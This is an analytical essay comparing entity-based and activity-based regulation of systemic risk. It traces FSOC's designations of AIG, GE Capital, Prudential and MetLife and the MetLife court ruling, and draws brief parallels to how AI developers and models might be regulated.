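# Regulating firms or regulating activities: systemic-risk designation from MetLife to AI

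## Regulating a firm or regulating an activity

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm, market or system spreads and damages the wider economy or society. Governments try to limit it in two broad ways. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of characteristics such as its size, its spending or its importance to others. Activity-based regulation applies to an activity, such as short-term borrowing or mortgage lending, whoever carries it out.

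Since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the United States has regulated both individual financial firms and risky financial activities. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of financial regulators that can designate a company as a potential threat to the financial system, which subjects it to extra rules. FSOC designated four companies, including American International Group (AIG), an insurer that the government had rescued in 2008, and MetLife, another insurer, which overturned its designation in court in 2016. Regulators have disagreed since then over whether to designate firms or regulate risky activities. Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face much the same choice. They can regulate large developers, particular models, or activities such as running autonomous agents, which are AI systems that take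 a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one.

### How trouble spreads

A transmission channel is a route by which one firm's trouble reaches others. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz 2019) describes two main channels for financial firms that are not banks. Through the counterparty channel, a failing firm's lenders and trading partners lose money because it cannot pay them. Through the asset liquidation channel, the firm sells its holdings quickly to raise cash, prices drop, and other institutions with the same assets lose capital. A run, in which creditors all demand their money at once, can set off both.

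Systemic risk can come from correlated losses among many small firms as well as from the collapse of a large one, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*. Its example of correlated losses is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than 1,000 smaller institutions failed.

Supervisors draw a related distinction, which Andrew Crockett (2000) set out in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* when he ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks. Microprudential supervision aims to limit the chance that any individual institution fails. Macroprudential supervision aims to limit the cost of financial distress to the economy. Crockett compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor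 gives equal and separate weight to each security, while a macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs. The microprudential standard is therefore uniform. The macroprudential standard is stricter for institutions whose failure would do more damage, and it depends on how likely institutions are to fail together.

Crockett argued for paying more attention to the financial system as a whole because judging it bank by bank risks a fallacy of composition. It is sensible for one bank to tighten its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, the economy weakens further and more of each bank's existing loans go bad. He therefore doubted the maxim that the system is stable as long as every institution is sound. Following it could lead supervisors to prevent failures that would harm nobody else, yet miss the combined effect of prudent behavior.

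### Trigger and substance

The words "entity" and "activity" tend to obscure the difference between a rule's trigger, which is the condition that brings someone under it, and its substance, which is what that person or company must then do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this distinction to sort proposals for AI. Model-based regulation applies because of a property of an AI model, usually its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Use-based regulation is activity-based regulation aimed at particular end uses, such as hiring or lending decisions. An entity-based trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. The trigger does not determine the substance, so a law that covers a company because of its spending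 can still require it to test each model.

Many financial rules combine the two approaches. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house regulates one activity, but in practice it may apply only to banks, in which case coverage depends on the type of firm. Three BIS economists, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), point out in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* that this mixture leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, which means moving business to wherever the rules are lighter.

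Borio and colleagues classify rules by their substance. They call a rule activity-based if regulators set its level by looking at one activity alone, and entity-based if regulators look at more than one part of a firm's balance sheet. In arguments over designation and over AI, people usually label a rule by what triggers it. The same mortgage cap can therefore be called activity-based in one literature and entity-based in the other, and this difference in labeling explains much of the apparent disagreement.

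### When each kind of rule is needed

Under the BIS economists' definition, the minimum capital requirement for banks is clearly entity-based because it ties one balance-sheet item (the bank's capital) to another (its risk-weighted assets). Liquidity requirements for banks and investment funds are entity-based for the same reason. Operating standards for payment services are activity-based, provided that regulators ignore whatever else the provider does. The countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up when lending across the economy grows too fast, is harder to classify. Regulators adjust it by watching an activity, but Borio and colleagues count it as entity-based because how tightly it binds depends on the bank's whole balance sheet.

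The choice between activity-based and entity-based rules depends on where the instability starts. An activity-based rule is the better tool when the activity can break down and cause a systemic event even though the firms performing it do not fail, and when regulators can constrain it effectively without reference to anything else those firms do. An entity-based rule is necessary when the danger comes from a combination of activities inside one firm, as it often does in finance. Leverage means funding assets with borrowed money, and liquidity transformation means funding assets that are slow to sell with money that creditors can call back quickly. Both involve the relation between what a firm owns and what it owes, so a rule covering only one side cannot control them. Borio and colleagues conclude that entity-based rules belong at the core of financial stability regulation, and they recommend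 adding activity-based rules as a second safeguard.

The micro/macro distinction cuts across this one, and all four combinations exist:

| | Microprudential | Macroprudential |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity-based** | Minimum capital requirements, the same for every bank | Capital surcharges for the largest global banks |
| **Activity-based** | Operating standards, the same for every payment provider | Operating standards that tighten with a provider's market share |

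The bottom right cell matters politically. Industry groups and regulators often defend activity-based rules as a level playing field, on the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation". Borio and colleagues answer that an activity-based rule designed with the whole system in mind will fall more heavily on whoever dominates the activity. Treating everyone alike is a separate choice from regulating by activity, and it may be the wrong one for stability.

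Their framework leaves a practical problem because business can move out of regulators' reach. The IMF (2014) illustrated this with a grid of three types of firm and four activities. If regulators cover only one type of firm, an activity can move to another type. If they cover only one activity, firms of all three types can switch to another.

How serious each gap is depends on what regulators can spot in advance. Kress and his co-authors think that dangerous firms are much easier to identify than dangerous activities. In 2008 creditors ran on commercial paper, repurchase agreements and securities lending, which are all forms of short-term borrowing, and they argue that financial engineers can devise almost endless other forms. Their argument is persuasive for borrowing but weaker where an activity is easy to define and many firms perform it in the same way. They also accept that correlated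 investments across many firms call for activity-based rules.

### Two worked examples

All the figures in both examples are invented.

Suppose that investors hold $100 billion of an asset whose price could drop sharply, and own nothing else. Any firm with more than $50 billion of assets is subject to extra rules, which let regulators inspect it, raise its capital requirement and plan for its failure. These rules apply if one firm holds the whole $100 billion, but not if twenty firms hold $5 billion each.

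If the price falls by 10%, the holders lose $10 billion in either case. If they all then sell a fifth of what they own, assets that were worth $20 billion before the fall reach the market, and the price falls again. The second fall may be the same size whether there is one seller or twenty. An activity-based rule would cover both arrangements. If it required anyone who holds the asset to fund 15% of it with their own capital, the single firm would need $15 billion and each small firm $0.75 billion, and all of them would survive a 10% loss with a third of their capital left.

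Another weakness of the entity threshold is that the large firm could leave the regime by splitting into twenty, without anyone selling any of the asset. But the example depends on the twenty firms acting alike. If some sold early, some late and some not at all, the small holders would do less harm than the giant, whose creditors all depend on one balance sheet. A flat 15% does not account for this difference in harm.

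The second example is the opposite case, in which one firm has $200 billion of assets and five business lines, each with customers or lenders who could demand cash at short notice. A separate activity-based rule for each line caps the possible demand at 3% of the firm's assets. Possible demand on each line is only 2%, or $4 billion, so each complies. But the firm keeps a single cash buffer of 5%, or $10 billion, for all five lines.

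| Lines facing their full demand | Cash needed | Buffer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | $10 billion | none |
| 2 | $8 billion | $10 billion | none |
| 3 | $12 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Whether this is dangerous depends on how the demands are related. If each line has a one-in-ten chance of facing its full demand in any year and the five chances are independent, the probability that three or more coincide is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. If a single event sets off all five, such as a rumor that the firm is insolvent, the buffer instead fails in 10% of years. Kress and colleagues argue that the single event is the realistic case, because creditors who learn that a firm is in trouble withdraw their money in whatever way they can. AIG faced demands from its derivatives and its securities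 lending at the same time.

Tightening the activity rules to a cap of 1% per line would bring the total down to 5%, which the buffer could cover. But the cap would also restrict a firm with one business line and the same buffer, which could safely have carried 5%, and it would be too loose for a firm with eight lines. The right cap for each activity depends on what else the firm does, and an activity-based rule, as Borio and colleagues define it, leaves that out. An entity-based rule can require the buffer to cover the sum of the demands, which for this firm is 10% of assets.

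### FSOC's powers under the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress gave FSOC a tool for each kind of problem, but made the tools very unequal. FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury secretary, who chairs it; the heads of the Federal Reserve (the U.S. central bank) and seven other federal agencies; and an independent member with insurance expertise.

The power to designate covers only nonbank financial companies, which the U.S. Code defines as companies that are not bank holding companies and are "predominantly engaged" in financial activities. Those activities must account for at least 85% of a company's consolidated annual revenues or consolidated assets. Insurers and asset managers can qualify. The definition excludes securities exchanges, clearing agencies and several other kinds of market operator. It also excludes a retailer or technology company that earns, for example, 30% of its revenue from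 lending and holds a similar share of its assets in that business, however large the business is. A finance subsidiary can meet the definition in its own right, as General Electric's did.

Section 113 allows FSOC to designate a nonbank financial company, which places it under Federal Reserve supervision, if FSOC finds that either of two standards applies. The first is that material financial distress at the company, a state close to insolvency, could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The second is that the company's activities could pose the same threat because of characteristics such as their scale, their mix or how closely they tie the company to others. This standard does not require FSOC to assume any distress. Despite the word "activities", it is also entity-based, because the decision applies to one named company and not to its competitors.

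Congress required FSOC to consider ten factors, including leverage, reliance on short-term funding and how much other agencies already regulate the company, as well as any other risk-related factor that FSOC thinks appropriate. Congress did not define a threat to financial stability. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, a 2026 proposal, would require the potential damage to the broader economy to be "severe".

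A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, or seven votes when every seat is filled. The chair, who is the Treasury secretary, must vote in favor and can therefore block a designation alone. *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial companies*, FSOC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats these terms and also allows FSOC to ask the Federal Reserve to examine a company when the available information is not enough to determine whether it is a threat. The company can demand a hearing before the decision becomes final and can challenge it in court afterwards. FSOC must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

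Section 113 only provides for designating companies. Section 165 requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for designated companies than for companies that pose less risk. The U.S. Code requires these standards to cover risk-based capital and leverage, liquidity, overall risk management, concentration limits, and a plan for taking the company through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve may replace the capital and leverage rules with equally strict controls if they do not suit the company's business, as with a firm that manages other people's assets. A designated company may not have credit exposure to any one unaffiliated company above 25% of its own capital stock and surplus. These standards apply to the whole firm, and the five-line firm needed a rule like the liquidity requirement.

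Section 165 also applies to bank holding companies with $250 billion or more in assets, which come under it automatically. Thresholds and designations both create what the Congressional Research Service calls "cliffs", where two similar firms face very different rules because only one is covered. Congress anticipated this problem in section 115, which lets FSOC advise the Federal Reserve on these standards but requires FSOC to avoid, as far as possible, recommendations under which a small change in a company's circumstances would sharply change its rules. It is hard to judge how well the standards would have suited nonbank companies, because the Federal Reserve never completed the relevant regulations.

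Section 120 is the tool for regulating activities, and the one relevant to the twenty small firms. If FSOC finds that an activity or practice could increase the risk of serious liquidity, credit or other problems spreading among financial companies and markets, it may recommend that the existing regulators apply new or stricter standards, up to prohibiting the activity. It must first consult the regulators, invite public comment and take account of costs to long-term economic growth. The voting threshold is also lower, because the law specifies no special majority and a simple majority of the serving members is enough.

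But FSOC can only recommend standards for an activity. Under the U.S. Code, a regulator that receives a recommendation must either adopt the standards, or similar ones that FSOC accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. If the regulator refuses, FSOC can only report the refusal to Congress. Where a company has no primary financial regulator, FSOC's remaining step is to recommend legislation. Three of the four companies that FSOC designated were insurers, which the states supervise. The Congressional Research Service notes that arguably no federal agency would have jurisdiction over an insurance activity that FSOC judged systemically risky.

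## AIG's collapse and the four firms designated in 2013 and 2014

The American Action Forum, a think tank, has noted that AIG's collapse in September 2008 strongly influenced later financial regulation, including section 113. AIG, once the world's largest insurer, nearly went bankrupt because of businesses it had added to insurance. Some people still blame the company and the way regulators supervised it, while others blame the activities themselves.

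### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG began to expand beyond insurance in the 1980s. FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2017), which ended AIG's designation, traced the company's largest problems in the crisis to credit default swaps, securities lending and repurchase agreements.

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The seller collects a regular fee and promises to cover the buyer's loss if the bond defaults. AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary, sold swaps on securities built from American home loans. The business needed little cash at the start and was profitable. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who chaired the federal derivatives regulator, noted in FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members* (2017) that AIG's capital markets business brought in $2.66 billion of the company's $15.2 billion operating income in 2005. But AIG had to hand over collateral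 if the securities lost value, or if rating agencies downgraded them or AIG itself, so it could run out of cash before any of the securities defaulted.

AIG also lent out bonds that its insurance subsidiaries owned. The borrowers left cash as collateral, and AIG invested much of it in mortgage-backed securities. Borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash at short notice, but the mortgage securities became very hard to sell once house prices fell. By Giancarlo's figures, AIG owed $82 billion from this lending in 2007. It also borrowed through repurchase agreements, selling securities and promising to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price.

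When the housing market declined, rating agencies downgraded the mortgage securities and then AIG, and counterparties in all three markets demanded collateral. AIG had more than $1 trillion of assets at the end of 2007, but it could not turn enough of them into cash in time. Company and government officials looked for a private rescue, but AIG's complex structure and internal dealings made one harder to arrange.

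On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, AIG gave the government a 79.9% stake in exchange for an $85 billion loan (Schwarcz and Zaring, *Regulation by Threat*, 2017). The rescue grew to about $180 billion, according to Richard Cordray, a member of FSOC. The Treasury still held 61% of AIG's common stock in June 2012, according to *AIG Remains in TARP as TARP's Largest Investment* (2012), a report by SIGTARP, the bailout program's inspector general.

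### Two diagnoses

AIG had a supervisor for the whole group, although its collapse is often blamed on the lack of one. Its parent was a savings and loan holding company, and the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw such companies until the Federal Reserve took over in July 2011. Dozens of American and foreign regulators oversaw the subsidiaries. But no supervisor made AIG hold enough cash to meet demands from several of its businesses at once.

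People who blame the activities point out that a seller of swaps could take on enormous obligations without posting margin, the collateral that each side puts up when a contract begins and adds to as prices move. A securities lender could also take cash that it might have to return within days and invest it in assets that would take months to sell. Neither practice was unique to AIG, and specialist bond insurers sold similar protection on mortgage securities.

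Margin rules would have made AIG Financial Products post collateral when it sold credit protection. The portfolio would probably have been much smaller, and a downgrade would not have set off the first large demand for collateral. The rules would also have applied to every other seller. They would not have covered the $82 billion of securities lending, which needed a separate rule on how lenders may invest cash collateral. Together the two rules might have prevented most of the run, but someone would have had to identify both practices as dangerous before 2007. Kress and his co-authors doubt that regulators can reliably identify such practices in advance.

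Regulators could have imposed a firm-wide liquidity requirement on AIG without knowing which business would fail. It would have covered swaps, securities lending and repurchase agreements together, including the possibility that one downgrade would trigger all three. It would not have applied to the bond insurers, and it would have needed a capable supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision already had authority over AIG's parent company, so jurisdiction over the whole firm was not enough.

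Congress acted on both diagnoses in the Dodd-Frank Act, which moved most American swaps into markets with central clearing, standard margin and trade reporting, and let FSOC designate whole companies. AIG's failure supports both reforms and gives little reason to prefer either one alone.

### FSOC's procedure for choosing firms

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) published its rule and guidance on designation in April 2012, after three rounds of public comment. Insurers argued that their products were easy to replace and that they relied little on borrowing or short-term debt. Asset managers made a similar case. FSOC refused to exempt any industry in advance.

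The guidance defines a threat to financial stability as damage to lending or financial markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". When judging the effects of a company's material financial distress, FSOC assumes that the financial industry is already under stress and the economy is weak.

FSOC then looks for the three transmission channels listed in the guidance: exposure, asset liquidation, and critical function or service. The first two correspond to the counterparty and asset liquidation channels that Kress and his co-authors describe. The third covers a company that stops providing something markets rely on and no one else can readily supply.

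The review has three stages. Stage 1 is a numerical filter that uses existing public and regulatory data. A company moves to stage 2 if it has at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and meets at least one of five other thresholds. The table compares the thresholds with AIG's figures, as FSOC and Giancarlo gave them.

| Stage 1 threshold | AIG, 2007 | AIG, 2012 | AIG, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
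| $50 billion of total consolidated assets | $1,048 billion | $549 billion | $498 billion |
| $30 billion of credit default swaps written on the company | – | $70 billion | $9.4 billion |
| $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities | $18 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion of total debt | $176 billion | $73 billion | $31 billion |
| Assets 15 times equity | 9.3 times | 5.0 times | 5.4 times |
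| Short-term debt equal to 10% of assets | 15.2% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The comparison with FSOC's thresholds is approximate because the debt figures leave out repurchase agreements and securities lending, which FSOC's debt threshold includes. AIG in 2007 would still have easily exceeded the thresholds for derivative liabilities, debt and short-term debt. It was well below the leverage threshold, even though it was months away from failure.

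The credit default swap threshold counts swaps that other people trade on the company's own default, which indicates how many institutions might lose money if the company failed. Swaps that the company itself sells, which ruined AIG, appear under derivative liabilities instead. That measure records only contracts on which the company is currently losing money, so a seller of protection can look harmless until prices move against it.

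FSOC chose the thresholds partly by checking them against the crisis. Bear Stearns, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers would all have met the debt threshold. Because thresholds fitted to past failures may miss a new kind of firm, FSOC kept the right to review any company, even one below them. That discretion makes FSOC less likely to overlook a risky firm, but it also makes it harder for a company to predict whether it will be reviewed.

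In stage 2, FSOC studies each remaining company using information that regulators already have or that the company volunteers. In stage 3, it notifies the company and collects confidential information directly from the company. FSOC can then propose a designation, which gives the company 30 days to request a hearing.

The guidance sorts the statutory factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over a company's services) indicate how much harm the company's distress would do. Leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch, and existing regulatory scrutiny indicate how vulnerable it is to distress. The first legal standard concerns what would happen if the company were in distress, but the guidance does not explain how much the likelihood of distress should then count. MetLife later argued this point in court.

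### The four designations

FSOC proposed to designate AIG, GE Capital and Prudential on June 3, 2013, and MetLife in 2014. It relied on the material-distress standard for all four.

| Company | Final designation | Vote | End of designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 8, 2013 | Unanimous | FSOC rescinded it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 8, 2013 | 9–0, one recusal | FSOC rescinded it in June 2016 |
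| Prudential | September 19, 2013 | 7–2, one recusal | FSOC rescinded it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 18, 2014 | 9–1 | A court overturned it in March 2016 |

AIG did not contest its designation. FSOC's main reason, given in *Basis of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination* (2013), was the risk of a run by AIG's 18 million life insurance and retirement customers. That risk had little to do with what went wrong in 2008. AIG Financial Products had already cut its derivatives from $1.6 trillion in face value to $127 billion by the end of 2012.

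Many life policies and annuities are long-term on paper but let customers take out cash early with little or no penalty. FSOC reasoned that if AIG were close to failure, customers might cash out even policies that carried heavy surrender charges or tax penalties. AIG's life insurance subsidiaries held few highly liquid assets compared with what customers could withdraw, and regulators would generally have to approve any transfer of funds from its other insurers. To pay customers, the company would have to sell from a portfolio that included $152 billion of corporate bonds. The sales would push down bond prices, hurting other holders, and customers of other insurers might panic too.

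The other channels played a smaller part. FSOC conceded that individual firms' exposures to AIG might be small, but thought the exposures together could destabilize markets. It also noted that AIG insured 98% of the Fortune 500 companies and that competitors would struggle to replace some of its specialized policies quickly.

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, looked more like the firms that failed in 2008. It was the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States, with $43 billion outstanding, or 3.3% of the market. Most of the buyers were large financial institutions, including money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts. FSOC feared that a default could push some funds' share price below the usual $1 and start a run on the rest. GE Capital also financed 243,000 commercial customers and 57 million consumers. FSOC voted nine to none to designate it,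 with the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recused, according to the council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013), which also covers GE Capital. GE Capital did not ask for a hearing.

Prudential contested its designation, and two voting members took its side. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination* (2013) records that Edward DeMarco, acting head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Roy Woodall, the independent member with insurance expertise, opposed the designation. The state insurance regulators' representative, John Huff, also objected but had no vote. ThinkAdvisor's *Tangled up in Pru* (2013) reported that the majority stressed that Prudential's largest derivatives counterparties had other significant exposures to it. In a dissent quoted by Carrier Management (2013), DeMarco replied that no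 large financial institution had more than a trivial share of its equity at risk. Woodall called the majority's scenarios "antithetical to a fundamental and seasoned understanding of the business of insurance".

DeMarco's objection was serious because the guidance describes the exposure channel as losses large enough to materially impair the firms that suffer them. If no single firm would lose much, the case for designation depends on adding up small losses, or on the asset liquidation channel and the idea that policyholders would run. Woodall argued that insurance customers do not behave like bank depositors.

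Prudential decided not to sue. In a statement quoted in American Banker's *Prudential drops attempt to overturn systemic designation*, it promised to work with regulators on standards that recognized the differences between insurers and banks.

MetLife was the country's largest life insurer. FSOC (2014) reported that it had notified an unnamed company of a proposed designation on September 4, 2014, and held a hearing for that company in the autumn. FSOC designated MetLife in December, citing mainly the exposure and asset liquidation channels. Woodall cast the only vote against, and MetLife challenged the decision in court.

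### How AIG and Prudential got out

FSOC reviewed AIG's designation in 2014 and 2015 and kept it both times. In July 2017 AIG asked for its release, and FSOC agreed on September 29. AIG's debt had fallen by 58% since 2012, mostly because it had sold its aircraft-leasing business. It had also sold its mortgage insurer, and traders held far fewer credit default swaps on it. But its total assets had fallen by only 9%.

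The decision depended at least as much on a change in FSOC's analysis. The council found that AIG's capital markets obligations were small compared with the large sums customers could still withdraw on demand, and it acknowledged that those withdrawals posed a material liquidity risk. But after studying how customers had behaved at other troubled insurers, it concluded that surrender charges and similar deterrents would keep enough of them from withdrawing to prevent a disruptive sale of assets.

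Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, dissented. He argued that the evidence came from much smaller insurers that had failed in milder conditions, so it was of little use for judging a company of AIG's size in a severe crisis. He also thought that AIG would be as hard to wind down as before. Gelzinis (2017), writing for the Center for American Progress, raised a related concern about forced sales, noting that AIG still held $134 billion of corporate bonds, down from $152 billion in 2013.

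Gruenberg was right that the evidence was weak, but the same weakness affects the 2013 designation. The only comparable case is AIG in 2008, and the government rescued it before anyone could see what its policyholders would have done in a failure. FSOC had no good estimate of the risk of a run in either year, so its conclusions depended largely on whether it gave the benefit of the doubt to the company or to the financial system.

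Two other members raised legal objections. Melvin Watt, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, said that FSOC had to consider the second standard in section 113, on the nature and mix of a company's activities, before it could release AIG. It had never done so. Cordray also objected that only six of the ten members had supported the release, which needed the same two-thirds majority as a designation. Three members had voted against and one had recused himself, so six votes were enough only if the recused member did not count.

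Some of the majority objected to designation itself. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, argued that singling out one firm among similar competitors was arbitrary and tended to reward the politically well connected. He also thought designation was backward-looking, since AIG in 2017 had little in common with the AIG of 2007 except its name.

Prudential waited longer to be released. FSOC staff had advised against releasing it at the 2014 review, according to the council's minutes (FSOC, 2014). The review that released it ran from May 2016 to October 2018, according to the National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation*. Watt agreed this time that Prudential no longer met the distress standard, but he repeated that FSOC had never applied the other standard. The decision left no nonbank financial company designated under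 section 113.

### GE Capital and the question of where the business went

In June 2016, GE Capital became the first company FSOC itself released from designation. It is the clearest example of an off-ramp, a way for a firm to avoid or end a designation by removing the risk that prompted it. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the release showed that designation is "a two-way process", as quoted in American Banker's *GE Capital no longer a systemic threat*.

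The figures come from FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016). The later column shows figures for the end of 2015, adjusted for sales completed in early 2016.

| GE Capital, $ billions | End of 2012 | End of 2015, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 549 | 265 |
| Loans and leases | 277 | 72 |
| Commercial paper | 43 | 5 |
| Deposits | 47 | 9 |
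| All short-term funding | 98 | 14 |
| Highly liquid assets | 57 | 77 |

These changes removed most of what had worried FSOC in 2013 and, by its measures, made a run on GE Capital much less likely and much less harmful. The company's share of the commercial paper market fell from 3.3% to less than 0.1%, and money market funds no longer held any of its paper. Its short-term funding was nearly twice its highly liquid assets at the end of 2012, and less than a fifth of them after the changes.

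Schwarcz and Zaring accept that FSOC cannot identify dangerous firms precisely. They argue that designation is useful mainly as a threat, which discourages firms from risky strategies and pushes other regulators to act before FSOC does. They count the firms' responses to designation as evidence for this theory. GE Capital sold the operations that FSOC had objected to, AIG followed a similar course, and investors or managers at MetLife urged it to do the same.

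It is harder to show that designation caused GE Capital to shrink. When GE announced the main sell-off in April 2015, it gave four reasons. The market had changed for large finance companies that relied on wholesale borrowing, some assets were worth more to other owners, prices were good, and a smaller finance arm would fit better with GE's industrial businesses. GE did not list designation, although the first reason could include the cost of regulation. GE also had reasons to present the decision as commercial.

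The timing also does not settle whether designation drove GE's decision. The Federal Reserve set GE Capital's stricter standards only in July 2015, two years after the designation and three months after GE announced its plan. Tarullo (2015), in *Draft final order to apply enhanced prudential standards to General Electric Capital*, told the Board that the draft was already tailored to the coming sales. If designation drove GE's decision, it did so through the expected cost of the rules. AIG and Prudential faced the same prospect without selling half of their assets, so the threat alone was not enough to cause GE's sales. It probably strengthened a commercial case that GE already had.

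GE Capital had moved about $272 billion of assets to other owners since 2012 through sales and spin-offs. The largest pieces were $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing, $87 billion in Synchrony, a consumer lender that became a separate company, and $50 billion of commercial real estate. Goldman Sachs's bank took over the last U.S. deposits. AIG also sold businesses to other firms. The leasing company AerCap bought its aircraft business and took on about $21 billion of that business's debt, and Arch Capital bought its mortgage insurer, which had $186 billion of coverage in force.

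Whether this counts as success depends on the kind of risk. Moving a loan to a new owner makes the system safer if the new owner's funding cannot be withdrawn suddenly, or if the failure of several smaller owners would do less harm than the failure of one large one. Goldman Sachs already faced the Federal Reserve's stricter standards as a large bank holding company, so the deposits stayed within regulators' reach. But if many smaller lenders fund the same assets with short-term borrowing and sell at the same time in a crisis, breaking up one firm achieves much less. FSOC showed that GE Capital itself became safer, but did not follow the assets to their buyers to see whether the financial system did too.

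Part of the risk also moved to GE, an industrial company, which guaranteed or took over nearly all of GE Capital's debt and gave it a $42 billion credit line. FSOC treated this as protection for GE Capital's creditors, but acknowledged that it is good protection only if GE is sound when GE Capital is in trouble.

After its release, GE Capital had $265 billion of assets and far more than $20 billion of debt, so it would still have met the stage 1 thresholds. The Federal Reserve had supervised it as a savings and loan holding company before 2013, but it lost that status in December 2015, after GE separated from Synchrony. From June 2016 no American regulator supervised GE Capital as a whole. The Kansas Insurance Department oversaw its remaining U.S. insurance business, and British regulators supervised its operations outside the United States.

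## The court case that ended MetLife's designation

GE Capital got off FSOC's list by selling the businesses that had worried the council. MetLife instead sued in January 2015. It first argued, unsuccessfully, that FSOC had no power to designate it because it was not a nonbank financial company.

The claim depended on the 85% test. MetLife held more than 30% of its assets abroad and earned more than 25% of its revenue there. The Dodd-Frank Act takes its list of financial activities from banking law. In that list, the entry for insurance covers insuring "in any State", and the entry for insurers' investments mentions "relevant State law". If foreign insurance did not count as financial, MetLife would fall short of 85% for both assets and revenue.

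FSOC replied that MetLife had told the Federal Reserve the opposite in 2000, when it wanted to become a financial holding company. MetLife's list of financial subsidiaries then included a life insurer in Uruguay. Rosemary Collyer, the federal district judge in Washington who heard the case, sided with FSOC on this point. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found that MetLife had dropped one of its arguments and raised others too late. She added that the assets test counts anything "related to" financial activities, which plainly includes an insurer's foreign subsidiaries.

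MetLife won on narrower points. *Order* (Collyer, 2016) rescinded the designation on March 30, 2016, and gave MetLife judgment on Count IV (its vulnerability to distress), part of Count VI (the threat to the economy) and Count VII (cost).

The Dodd-Frank Act lets a court ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that standard, a judge may not replace the agency's judgment with her own and must uphold a decision that has a rational basis. But the agency must consider the relevant factors, and if it departs from a published policy, it must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons, as the Supreme Court explained in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009). Collyer therefore ruled on the designation without deciding whether MetLife was dangerous.

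### Whether FSOC had to assess MetLife's vulnerability

FSOC's 2012 guidance reserved three of its six categories for judging how vulnerable a company is to distress. When FSOC designated MetLife, it assumed distress and used all six categories to study the effects. Judge Collyer held that this reversed the guidance. FSOC was free to change its approach if it admitted and explained the change, but its lawyers insisted that nothing had changed. At a hearing in February 2016, they added that even if FSOC had changed course, it had explained why when it said that a vulnerability test would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer replied that this argument came too late, and that FSOC had made the remark about the statute, not its guidance.

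The government appealed. Its lawyers, Mizer, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Brief for Appellant*, argued that Congress never asked how likely a company is to fail. Section 113 asks whether distress "could" pose a threat, and a neighboring section directs FSOC toward companies that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress. FSOC had promised in the guidance to look at three categories, they continued, and it had looked at them:

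- MetLife's total leverage was higher than that of all but one of its peers.
- Customers could cash out more than half of the $275 billion of liabilities in its general account, $50 billion of it with little or no penalty.
- Nobody supervised the group as a whole, because MetLife had left federal oversight when it sold its bank.

They also relied on the rule that courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), so an agency that designated a firm today, whether an insurer or an AI developer, could expect less deference.

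The argument about the statute is good, and Collyer did not reject it. She accepted that FSOC may interpret the law and objected only that it had dropped its published interpretation without saying so. The argument about the guidance is weak. MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) gives the best answer to it, which is that FSOC had no reason to sort the six categories into two groups if all of them measure the effects of distress. While collecting information about MetLife, FSOC had also told state regulators that it would assess vulnerability. MetLife learned of this only after the court ordered FSOC to hand over more of its records.

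The judge went too far in equating "vulnerability" with "likelihood", which she did partly because FSOC's guidance had described highly leveraged companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable". A regulator can call a company fragile without estimating the probability that it will fail. FSOC could have based such a judgment on its findings about leverage and withdrawals. MetLife had contrary evidence, since its insurance subsidiaries had kept far more capital than regulators required throughout 2008 and 2009. FSOC could have weighed this evidence against its findings in a few pages. Instead, it wrote that the three categories served to measure effects, and it lost on this issue as a result.

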